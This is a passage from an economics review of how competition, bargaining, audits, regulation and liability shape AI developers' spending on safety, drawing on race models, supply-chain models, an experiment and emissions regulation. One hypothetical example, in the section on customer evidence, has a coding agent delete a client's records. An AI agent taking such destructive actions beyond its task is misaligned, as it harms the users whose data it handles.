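For AI, Kranton's view of price cuts seems more realistic. A developer might charge less because it has found a cheaper way to run its model, so a bank could hardly treat a discount as proof of skimping on safety. But her argument also depends on customers staying after a discount attracts them. This is most likely when many companies are choosing their first AI supplier and will find it costly to change later. Companies that can send the same questions to any model would leave when another supplier offered a discount. Price competition therefore probably reduces safety spending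 most while customers are still choosing their suppliers.

### Evidence from AI customers

It remains uncertain how much AI customers reward or punish developers for their safety records. Anthropic lost a contract when the Pentagon broke with it, but the dispute was over conditions of use, so it is not evidence of how buyers treat a developer whose safety work has failed.

Revenue and usage after a disclosed incident would be more relevant, but in a growing market both can rise even if the incident drove some customers away. Customers may also stay only because their contracts haven't ended. A better test would compare renewal rates for contracts that came up for renewal shortly before the incident and shortly after it.

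An incident may reveal a problem that the developer shares with its rivals, which can make it hard to isolate the effect of the developer's own record by comparing their growth. Suppose a coding agent deletes a client's records, and customers conclude that no company's agents are safe with such access. Before the incident, the developer and a rival of the same size were each growing by 10 percent a quarter. Afterwards, the developer grows by 4 percent and the rival by 7. One explanation is that the loss of trust in all agents reduced each company's growth by 3 points, and the developer lost another 3 because of its own record. But if the customers who left the developer all went to the rival, the general loss of trust reduced each company's growth by 4.5 points, and the developer lost only 1.5 points because of its own record, which the rival gained. The growth figures can't distinguish between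 these explanations.

A shared problem also weakens customers' threat to leave. In Hörner's model, customers leave because they can find a better firm. If they think every developer is equally risky, they gain nothing by switching, so a developer could keep nearly all its customers after a serious failure, even if those customers care about safety.

If customers can't tell developers apart at all, each developer bears only part of the damage it causes. Klein and Leffler note that quality then declines, because one firm's failure reduces sales across the industry. Suppose a failure that would have cost one developer all its future profit instead costs each of five equal developers a fifth of its future profit. Each then needs a margin five times as large to stay careful. If customers always find out, the required margin rises from 0.11 to 0.56.

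Researchers could learn more by separating incidents that exposed one developer's carelessness from those that any developer might have suffered. They would also have to allow for differences in disclosure, since a developer that monitors its models closely will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't. If customers punish a developer for reporting incidents, they discourage it from monitoring.

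A reliable estimate of how many customers leave after an incident would show how much a developer loses when a failure comes to light, but the theory also requires an estimate of how often skimping goes unnoticed. Even if customers abandoned every developer they caught skimping, a measure against a failure that exposes skimping one year in a hundred would still need a margin of 11 times its cost.

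## Models of competition among AI developers

A developer with loyal customers may still cut its safety work if it fears that a rival will reach the next big advance first. Most economic models of competition between AI developers describe this kind of race. They leave out hold-up because the winner receives a prize without bargaining over it. Tsoy, like Laufer and colleagues, instead studies the supply chain between the company that creates an AI model and the companies that adapt or use it.

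### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of a race between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability, and all teams simultaneously choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

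Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The weaker team is willing to give up all safety, which would give it a score of 0.6. The stronger team can win only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If its lead were only 0.1, the chance would be 90 percent.

In this model, teams that know more about each other are less safe. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If two teams know both capabilities, the stronger one leads by a third on average, so the winner's safety level averages 0.33. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, because a small cut in safety probably won't decide the race. With five teams, the winner's safety level falls to an average of 0.17 when they know all the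 capabilities and to 0.2 when they know none.

Developers would take fewer risks if losing the race hurt them less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends an earlier race model by letting developers agree in advance to share the winner's gains. If no developer is clearly ahead yet, such an agreement can in theory lead to full safety and leave every developer better off.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

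In a simplified model, firms sacrifice more safety when they have more rivals. Suppose firms split equal budgets between speed and safety, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on speed. Each firm wants to win without causing a disaster. In equilibrium, each of *n* firms spends a fraction (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 47 percent with ten. The fraction rises because extra speed improves a firm's chance of winning proportionally more when it has more rivals. If all firms start with equal spending on speed, a firm that doubles its own raises its chance from 50 to 67 percent with one rival, but nearly doubles it, from 10 to 18 percent, with nine.

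Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. For example, AGI might be worth 1 to the winner if it goes well, but have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 2. The winner's expected value is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a firm without rivals wouldn't build it. But if four others are racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose 0.8, while one that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to lose 0.68.

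Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a larger catastrophe wouldn't deter firms from deploying. Every firm bears the same loss whichever one deploys, so the loss cancels out of each firm's decision about when to deploy.

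*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful. It examines a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm is above a safety threshold. Higher risk, faster progress in safety and greater patience make it easier for the firms to hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria.

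The two papers differ in what a firm can achieve by slowing down. A firm gains no safety by waiting if its rival will deploy regardless. If both firms can adjust their speed during the race, one that slows down can give the other a reason to do the same.

### Deploying too early or waiting for a rival

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when developers release a system, rather than how much they spend on making it safe. Two developers each have a system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each either deploys its system or tests it privately. Deployment shows everyone whether the system is safe, because an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, after which its developer pays damages and withdraws it. A developer that tests first can still deploy in the second period, but if its rival already has a safe system on the market, the rival keeps more than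 half of that market.

Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and there is a 72 percent chance that both are safe. A safe system earns 1 per period, or half that if two developers share the market equally. A catastrophe causes 5 in damages, which the developers also share if both deployed. Private tests always find the problem, and the two periods count equally.

Deployment in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because the expected gain (0.8 × 1) is less than the expected damages (0.2 × 5). Since tests would reveal the same information without the damages, the two developers together do best by waiting. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market an early developer keeps.

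| Share the early developer keeps | Deploying while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival waits | Deploying when the rival deploys | Waiting when the rival deploys | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 | Both deploy |

At 80 percent, both developers deploy early, although each would earn 0.10 more if both waited. At 70 percent, neither would deploy alone, but each would if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of race as driven by the fear of missing out.

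Similar technology makes a race more likely. An early start is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, and this happens more often if they share strengths and flaws. If the two risks in the example were independent, both systems would be safe only 64 percent of the time. At an 80 percent share, the early start would then be worth 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.19, which is less than its cost of 0.2, so both developers might wait.

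But similar technology also lets one developer learn from the other's experience. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, damages are 7, the early developer keeps 60 percent, and private tests find only 70 percent of problems. If both deploy at once, each expects to earn 0.10. But a developer that waits while its rival deploys expects 0.32, because it learns from the rival whether its own system is safe. The rival expects to lose 0.12, so it also prefers to wait. Neither deploys, and each expects only 0.04.

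Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging it by the developers' joint profit. When a catastrophe would do great harm to everyone else, society is usually better off if both developers wait, so the public may gain from this hesitation.

Higher damages can correct a single developer's timing without equaling the whole harm. Suppose consumers gain 1.4 for each 1 of the developer's profit, and a catastrophe costs society 12. The developer receives 1/2.4 of the total benefit, so it weighs the risk correctly if it pays the same fraction of the harm, which is 5. The example with perfect tests used this figure, yet two competing developers could still deploy too early.

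These results depend on an early developer keeping its advantage and on developers being able to withdraw an unsafe system without further harm. If they couldn't withdraw it, deployment would still reveal the danger, but too late to avoid the damage.

### One provider with competing customers

In Tsoy's model, a provider does safety training and then bargains over fees with its customers, which are competing companies. The customers can add their own training before they decide how much to sell. More training reduces everyday accidents, which cost the customers money.

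A customer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from competitors. Each customer therefore does more training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of its gain is another customer's loss. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two customers with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for 15 percent more training than is best for the industry. Five customers with very similar services (0.8) aim for 92 percent more.

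Customers may do more training than is best for the industry but less than is best for everyone. When Tsoy includes consumers' gains from lower prices and larger sales, the two customers do too little training and the five still do too much. This calculation leaves out harm to consumers from the accidents.

The provider has the opposite problem, because its training helps every customer but it recovers only part of that value through fees. Suppose the provider and each customer have equal bargaining power, customers pay a fixed subscription, and the benefit of the provider's training grows with the square root of the data it uses. Then, as long as customers still do some training themselves, the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This is the same fraction as in the earlier square-root example of hold-up.

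Usage-based fees make this worse. They raise a customer's cost per sale, which weakens the customer against its competitors, so it resists a high fee more strongly. With the five very similar customers, the provider would use only about an eighth of the best amount of data.

The provider's underinvestment doesn't always lead to more accidents. Suppose each customer wants a total of 100 units of safety training. Each adds 40 units if the provider's work is worth 60 to them, and 60 if it is worth only 40. The customers are equally safe in both cases, but ten customers together do 200 more units of training when the provider does less. Accidents increase only if the provider would otherwise have done more than the total each customer wants.

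In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a case with several providers, where each customer has a preliminary agreement with one provider but could switch to another. Tsoy assumes that switching is difficult, because otherwise price competition would eliminate the providers' profits and they would leave the market. The possibility of switching lowers fees but doesn't change how much safety training anyone does.

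Suppose access is worth 1 to a customer, and extra safety training would raise this to 1.2. If the provider and customer have equal bargaining power, the training raises the fee from 0.5 to 0.6. If the customer could instead get 0.4 from another provider, the two sides divide only the value above 0.4, so the training raises the fee from 0.3 to 0.4. The provider earns less when it has a competitor, but the extra training still raises its fee by 0.1.

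The effect of competition depends on how bargaining works. If developers bid for one contract, a second developer's safety measure can eliminate the first developer's return on its own. In Tsoy's appendix, the value of the alternative provider's offer is fixed regardless of the first provider's training. Lower fees could also make a provider leave the market, especially if it has few customers to share the cost of its training. Tsoy finds that if customers turned to openly available models instead, they would generally get less safety training, because no provider would do the shared part.

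### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues model an AI's creator and a specialist that adapts the AI for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The two share revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The creator then chooses how safe to make the AI, and the specialist sees that level and can raise it.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so half a unit costs 0.25 and a whole unit costs 1. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, so the final product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

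Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.8. The product already exceeds that level, but the creator can now do nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The creator then gets half of the revenue, 0.8, at no cost, which is more than the 0.75 it made before. The specialist would choose to add only 0.5, but it has to add 0.8 to comply. The standard therefore lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.8 and the specialist's profit from 0.75 to 0.16.

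A standard below 0.75 would change nothing, because the creator would earn less by relying on it than by doing its share. A standard of 1.2 would raise safety to that level, although the specialist would still do most of the work. In this example, rules for both companies produce the best outcome. If the creator has to reach 1 and the final product has to reach 2, each company adds one unit of safety and earns 2 − 1 = 1. Each does more than it would choose alone, but it also receives half the revenue from the other's extra work.

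Laufer and colleagues prove that weak standards backfire in a broad class of cases with quadratic costs, including when companies choose performance as well as safety. The problem doesn't occur if the regulator sets a standard only for the creator, because the specialist then has no obligation that the creator can exploit.

Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost functions and to the lack of bargaining and competition among customers in their model. How the creator is paid seems particularly important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the creator receives a fixed share of revenue and doesn't care how much the specialist spends. In Tsoy's, the provider bargains over its fee after doing its own training. If it does less training, the customer expects to spend more on meeting the standard and will only pay a lower fee.

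The numerical example supports this explanation. Suppose the creator adds its safety first and then bargains over a flat fee, which gives it half of what remains after the specialist's costs. The specialist keeps all the revenue from further safety, so it adds 1 instead of 0.5, while the creator still adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A weak standard of 1.4 changes nothing, because the creator's profit would fall from 0.75 to 0.42 if it did no safety work. Bargaining after the money is spent causes hold-up, but here it also prevents the creator from shifting its safety work to the specialist for free.

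### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the decisions of 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a race and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. Participants could see their opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

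From the fifth round on, a race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The participant who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or 50 in a tie. Unsafe choices also paid more than safe ones in every round, but a winner who had made them could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

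Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race.

The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose safe development, a single unsafe round was enough to win. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. With a maximum of 60 percent, the expected payoff rose to about 103. An opponent could respond by choosing unsafe development too, but both groups had a large incentive to choose it.

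Participants reacted to each other's choices. In the fullest statistical model, when the race was tied and a participant had last chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 84 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. When both had last chosen safe development, each step of the participant's lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This second estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113).

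The title's claim about falling behind also needs qualifying, because the effect of race position depended on what a participant had just done. When a participant had just chosen unsafe development and their opponent had chosen safe development, the estimates imply that being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely, raising the odds by about 19 percent per step. The stronger finding is that people copied their opponents.

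Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier, which means the estimates don't isolate cause and effect. All participants faced a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made them less safe. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe in most race models hurts everyone.

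### If safety spending were hidden

The next table compares the models. The last column is inferred from their assumptions, since most of them don't analyse secret spending on safety.

| Model | What safety means | Who can see it | Main result | Assumption behind it | If safety spending were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Chance that the winner's AI works safely | No rival, before choosing its own level | More teams and more information about capabilities raise the risk | Less safety means more speed | Survives |
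| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that lower the risk of catastrophe | Rivals, if a firm can make a credible commitment | More firms shift resources to speed | A large prize for being first | Survives, but commitments to safety lose their effect |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Keeping capabilities near a safety threshold | Both firms | Both can hold back | Each can respond to the other | Survives if firms can still see each other's progress |
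| Choi and colleagues | Whether a system causes a catastrophe | Its developer through tests, everyone after deployment | Developers deploy too early or wait for each other | An early start brings a larger market share | Largely survives, because tests are already private |
| Tsoy, customers | Training that prevents accidents | Competitors, before they decide how much to sell | More training than is best for the industry | Safer customers take sales from others | Survives in a weaker form |
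| Tsoy, provider | Training that helps all customers | Customers, before they bargain | Often too little training | The provider gets part of the value it adds | The provider does no extra training |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety level of the final product | The specialist, the regulator and the market | A weak standard can lower safety | The specialist fills any gap the creator leaves | Disappears if the specialist can't see the gap |

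When rivals can't see a firm's safety measures, the firm still has a reason to cut them if doing so makes it faster, but it can no longer slow its rivals by being careful. In the simplified contest, two firms each spend 33 percent of their budget on speed. If one visibly commits to 25 percent, the other does best by cutting its own share to 31 percent. The chance of disaster then falls from 33 to 28 percent, and both firms become more likely to win safely. If the rival can't see the commitment, it stays at 33 percent. The careful firm's chance of winning safely then drops from 33.3 to 32.1 percent, so it has no reason to be careful.

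Hidden progress causes a different problem from hidden safety spending. In Armstrong and colleagues' single race, teams are safer when they don't know how close their rivals are. But when firms try to hold back together over a long period, each needs to know whether the other is doing so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably see who has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for its rivals to give in.

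In Tsoy's model, customers would still have a reason to train because accidents raise their own costs. A customer gains a little more if its competitors can see that its costs have fallen, because they respond by selling less. Without that effect, the two customers in the earlier example would aim for 12 percent more training than is best for the industry, rather than 15 percent, and the five customers would aim for 61 percent more, rather than 92 percent.

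Hiding the training is much worse for the provider. The training benefits buyers, so the provider would do none beyond its baseline if customers couldn't see it. Customers who expected this would do more training themselves, at greater total cost. Safety would fall if the provider had previously done more training than customers would choose to do alone.

Secrecy has the opposite effect on Laufer and colleagues' result. Their weak standard backfires because the specialist sees how little the creator has done and makes up the difference. If the specialist had to plan its work without seeing the creator's, the creator couldn't count on this. In the numerical example, both companies would go back to adding 0.5, and the standard of 0.8 would do no harm. This still requires buyers to see and pay for the final product's safety. If they couldn't see it, neither company would add any safety without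 a standard, and a standard would help only if the regulator could check it.

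## Audits, rising standards and liability

A bank that can't see whether a developer has done its safety work could send in an auditor. Whether the audit leads to more safety work depends on who benefits from that work, because the bank will use what the audit finds when it bargains over the price.

### What an audit does to the developer's return

The earlier buyer-benefit measure costs 0.35 and is worth 0.6 to the bank, but it earns the developer nothing while it is hidden. If an auditor confirms it before the talks begin, the developer gets half of the benefit, or 0.3. That is enough to justify a measure costing 0.25, but not this one. Such audits needn't be compulsory, because a developer that has done the work gains by proving it, so the bank can treat a refusal as a sign that the work is missing.

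An audit can instead reduce adoption of an own-cost measure. In the running example, a quarter of developers adopt the hidden measure when both sides can hold out. If an auditor shows the bank which developers have it, the even-split price again leaves those developers too little to cover its cost, so adoption falls to zero. The total gain stays at 0.2, because delay had already cancelled the benefit of adoption. But if the measure also spared outsiders 0.4 of harm, the audit would leave them 0.1 worse off on average.

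The loss is larger in some of the other cases. Each row of the next table uses the running example's numbers unless it gives others.

| Case | Adoption if hidden | Adoption with an audit | Total gain if hidden | Total gain with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold out | 25% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both sides hold out, measure saves 0.06 and costs 0.035 | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0.225 | 0.20 |
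| Bank makes a new offer every year | 92% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Two developers, binding bids | 42% | 42% | 0.304 | 0.304 |

With binding bids, the audit changes nothing because the loser's cost determines the price. But it could help if the auditor published the result before the second developer decided whether to invest. That developer would see that a second measure would waste money, and the total gain would rise to 0.45.

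An audit helps most when a court will accept its findings, because the parties can then write the measure into a contract. Suppose the bank promises in advance to pay an extra 0.1 if the auditor certifies the measure. For both the own-cost and the buyer-benefit measure, the developer then makes 0.15 after all its costs, compared with 0.1 without the measure. The bank's gain rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The bank can't renegotiate the payment away, because it owes the money as soon as the auditor certifies the measure.

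This works only if the auditor is fairly accurate, because careless developers who pass collect the higher price and the extra payment without doing the work. With the buyer-benefit measure, the promise of 0.1 is enough only if the auditor passes at most one in eight careless developers.

### Calling in an outside judge

One side can also request an audit during the negotiation. Suppose a developer demands 1.3 for a model that it says gives fewer wrong answers, and the bank offers 1.0. Ekmekci and Zhang's model of ultimatums applies here too, because its outside judge can be an auditor instead of a court, and the auditor reveals whether each side's claim is justified.

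Even a developer with an unjustified claim may threaten to call in the auditor, hoping the bank will pay the higher price to avoid an audit. How often it bluffs depends on what the audit would cost the bank. If the audit would cost a tenth of the 0.3 gap between the two prices and always exposes a false claim, the bank will contest an ultimatum unless it is at least 90 percent sure that the claim is justified. In equilibrium, a tenth of ultimatums are then bluffs. This share rises to 60 percent if the audit would cost the bank 60 percent of the gap.

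These bluffs affect how the bank interprets silence. Suppose the bank thinks there is an even chance that the developer's claim is justified. When contesting costs little, a developer with a false claim issues ultimatums only about a ninth as often as one with a justified claim, so silence makes the claim less believable. When contesting costs 60 percent of the gap, a developer with a false claim issues ultimatums one and a half times as often as one with a justified claim, so silence makes the claim more believable.

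The right to call in an auditor can therefore help a developer whose claim is false. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, this happens only if the developer's initial reputation is neither too low nor too high. Suppose chances to call in the auditor come very often, an ultimatum costs the developer a tenth of the gap, and both sides would otherwise give in at the same rate. If contesting costs the bank 60 percent of the gap, a developer with a false claim can benefit when the bank initially thinks the claim is 40 to 90 percent likely to be justified. If contesting costs 10 percent of the gap, such a developer never benefits.

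Ekmekci and Zhang don't examine how a party acquires a justified claim. If a developer can acquire one by doing the safety work, a cheap audit should encourage that work, because it reduces the gain from pretending to have a justified claim.

### Why a firm may hide how cheap safety is

A regulator that discovers that safety costs little may require more of it, which economists call the ratchet effect. This resembles hold-up, except that the firm loses the return on its investment through a stricter rule rather than a lower price.

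*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985 working paper; published in *Econometrica*, 1988) studies a firm that carries out one project for a regulator in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the final cost, which depends on both efficiency and effort. After the first period, the regulator uses that cost to set the terms for the second.

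Suppose each unit of effort saves 1, effort *e* costs the firm's manager *e*²/2, and the firm keeps whatever it saves in the first period. The best effort is then 1. If the firm cuts its effort to 0.9, it saves 0.1 less but the manager's cost of effort falls by 0.095, so it loses only 0.005. The regulator sees costs that are 0.1 higher, concludes that the firm is less efficient, and offers it easier terms. In the second period, the firm can meet those terms with an effort of 0.9 while the regulator pays it for an effort of 1, so the firm gains 0.095.

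Every firm has this reason to imitate a slightly less efficient one. Laffont and Tirole prove that with a continuous range of efficiency levels, no first-period payment scheme can get every kind of firm to reveal how efficient it is. When the regulator is already fairly sure of the firm's efficiency, its best first-period scheme leads many kinds of firm to produce at the same cost. According to *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, the problem can persist in long relationships. If both sides are very patient and high productivity seems unlikely, everyone gets the same contract and the party offering it never learns anything about the other's productivity.

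Commitment would remove the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole show that the regulator would do best to promise the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. But it often can't make that promise, because one administration can't bind the next.

The same problem arises with safety standards. Suppose a standard of *x* benefits the public by *x* and costs a developer *x*²/2 to meet. Research costing 0.3 would halve the cost of meeting any standard.

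| | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Standard the regulator would choose | 1 | 2 |
| Developer's cost of meeting that standard | 0.5 | 1 |
| Public benefit minus that cost | 0.5 | 1 |
| Developer's cost if the standard is always 2 | 2 | 1 |

The research is worthwhile because it adds 0.5 and costs 0.3. But if the regulator adjusts the standard afterwards, the developer's cost doubles from 0.5 to 1, on top of what it spent on the research, so the developer is better off not looking for the cheaper method. If the regulator could commit to a standard of 2, the research would save the developer 1, so the developer would do it.

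A promise to leave the standard at 1 for a few years would not be enough to make the research worthwhile for the developer. Suppose the costs in the table are yearly, the developer pays for the research once, and next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's. The research saves the developer 0.25 a year until the regulator raises the standard, and costs it an extra 0.5 a year after that. The research would pay for itself only if the promise lasted at least 12 years. Few regulators could leave an AI standard unchanged for that long, or would want to, since new systems may bring new dangers.

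A regulator's commitment to a high standard is also hard to believe. If the developer skips the research and the regulator enforces the standard of 2 anyway, the public gains 2 at a cost of 2. A standard of 1 would have left a net benefit of 0.5, so the regulator is tempted to lower the standard. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, describes the same problem with rules that require investment before they take effect. Once firms have failed to invest, enforcing the rule can be very costly to society.

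### Car emissions and rival firms

The American car industry is a well-known example. Congress set strict emission standards in 1970, and manufacturers argued that they couldn't meet them. The government postponed the standards several times, and Congress weakened them in 1977. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models the manufacturers' incentives, treating the industry as a single group that chooses its research spending. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), the industry in this model underinvests if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve.

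Puller reports that analysts have accused manufacturers of holding back on purpose. The delays alone don't prove this, because an industry that found the technology difficult would also have asked for more time.

Puller's own model adds rivalry between firms. A firm that finds a cheap way to comply may want a tougher standard, because the standard will cost its competitors more. In his numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator that can't commit does no research. Regulation then achieves 83 percent of the possible improvement in welfare, compared with 98 percent if the regulator can commit. With two firms, it achieves 99 percent without commitment and 100 percent with it. If one firm held back, the other could do the research and raise its rival's costs.

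Puller gives examples of firms that welcomed stricter rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher standards. The oil company Unocal showed California's regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator's new standard overlapped with Unocal's patent, and courts later allowed the company to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

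An AI developer with an unusually cheap monitoring system might likewise ask the government to require monitoring from everyone. But this strategy works only if rivals can't copy the system. In Puller's example, neither firm does any research once 80 percent of each firm's technology leaks to the other. Leaks may be that large for developers that publish their safety methods or lose staff to competitors. Puller warns that his results are sensitive to the functions and numbers he chose, so the rivalry effect could be much weaker in another industry.

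### How liability changes who gains

A measure that protects only third parties earns the developer nothing in the negotiation, even if an auditor confirms it. Making the developer liable for the harm turns it into an own-cost measure, because preventing the harm then saves the developer money.

Suppose serving the bank costs the developer 0.2, and the system will cause strangers 0.6 of harm on average. A measure costing 0.35 would prevent all of that harm. Without liability, the developer's cost of serving the bank is 0.2 with or without the measure, so the developer skips it. With full liability, that cost is 0.8 without the measure and 0.2 with it, as in the running example.

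The developer can then face the same hold-up problem. The developer still doesn't pay for the measure if the bank can see it, and adoption rises only to 25 percent if the measure is hidden and both sides can hold out.

This problem doesn't arise if the developer owes the damages whether or not it makes the deal. A criminal who steals a model's weights can hurt strangers even if the bank never signs. Better security would save the developer 0.6 in expected damages even if the talks collapsed, so the bank can't bargain for a share of the saving. Because the developer keeps the whole saving, it pays the 0.35. Liability should therefore work better for encouraging general security than for preventing harm from one customer's use of the system.

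Full liability can also stop a deal that should not go ahead. Suppose the system is worth 1 to the bank, costs 0.8 to serve and causes 0.6 of harm to strangers. Preventing the harm would cost another 0.35, bringing the total cost to 1.15, which is more than the system is worth. Without liability, the two sides would still make the deal because they could ignore the harm and share a surplus of 0.2.

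### Who should pay for hallucinations

Liability can fall on the developer or the customer who uses the system. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare the two for hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. In their model, a professional such as a doctor consults an AI system before choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The developer privately decides how much to invest in accuracy. The doctor can check the system's advice at a cost, but may fail to catch an error. If the risky treatment goes wrong, the patient is harmed and the doctor's reputation suffers.

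If the doctor is liable, the developer invests nothing in accuracy beyond what is freely available, because accuracy is then a hidden buyer-benefit measure and investing in it doesn't raise the price. If the doctor could see the accuracy, the same liability rule would lead to the best level of investment. So an auditor who measured accuracy reliably could make it safe to leave liability with the customer.

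If the developer is liable, it invests to avoid damages, but less than would be best. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their model with a 30 percent chance that the treatment is dangerous, a harm of 20 to the patient, a loss of 4 to the doctor's reputation and a payoff of 4 to the doctor for treating. Their formulas imply that if the doctor follows favourable advice without checking it, a one-point rise in the system's reliability increases everyone's combined payoff by 0.044. The developer counts only the 0.03 it saves in damages and ignores the benefit to the doctor.

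Developer liability also gives the doctor less reason to check. Checking, in turn, weakens the developer's incentive to invest. A doctor who caught 80 percent of hallucinations would cut it from 0.03 to 0.006. De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checking can therefore make the AI system less accurate than is efficient.

They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves. While errors are common enough that checking is important, it can be better to hold the customer liable. Once systems are so reliable that nobody would check them anyway, only developer liability is still useful, because it leads to further investment. A compromise is to hold the developer liable only if the doctor checked the advice, but a court would have to verify the check, and some doctors would check only to escape liability. Splitting the damages has some of the benefits and drawbacks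 of each rule.

A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generated. They suggest that the promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to avoiding infringement. The promise turns a buyer-benefit measure into an own-cost one without requiring customers to inspect anything.

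In the model, the developer sets the price of the system and the doctor can only accept or refuse it. This assumption fits subscriptions better than large contracts. A hospital group that negotiated the price, and could see how much the developer had saved in damages, might capture part of that saving and so weaken the incentive to invest in safety that liability created.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

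Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would cause 1,000 of harm. The measure is worth 1 to society. But a developer with assets of 200 can lose no more than that, so the measure is worth only 0.2 to it. It would turn down the measure if it cost 0.5, although society would gain twice that amount.

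The developer has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. A measure that cut the harm from 1,000 to 300 would be worth nothing to it, because it would go bankrupt either way. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, the measure would reduce society's expected harm by 7. Liability therefore gives a developer some reason to prevent disasters but may give it none to limit their damage.

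Compulsory insurance could help by making sure that someone can pay the full 1,000. A measure that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would then save the insurer 1 on average. But if the insurer can't see the measure, it has to charge the developer the same premium with or without it, and the developer again gains nothing. Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer can inspect the developer's work.

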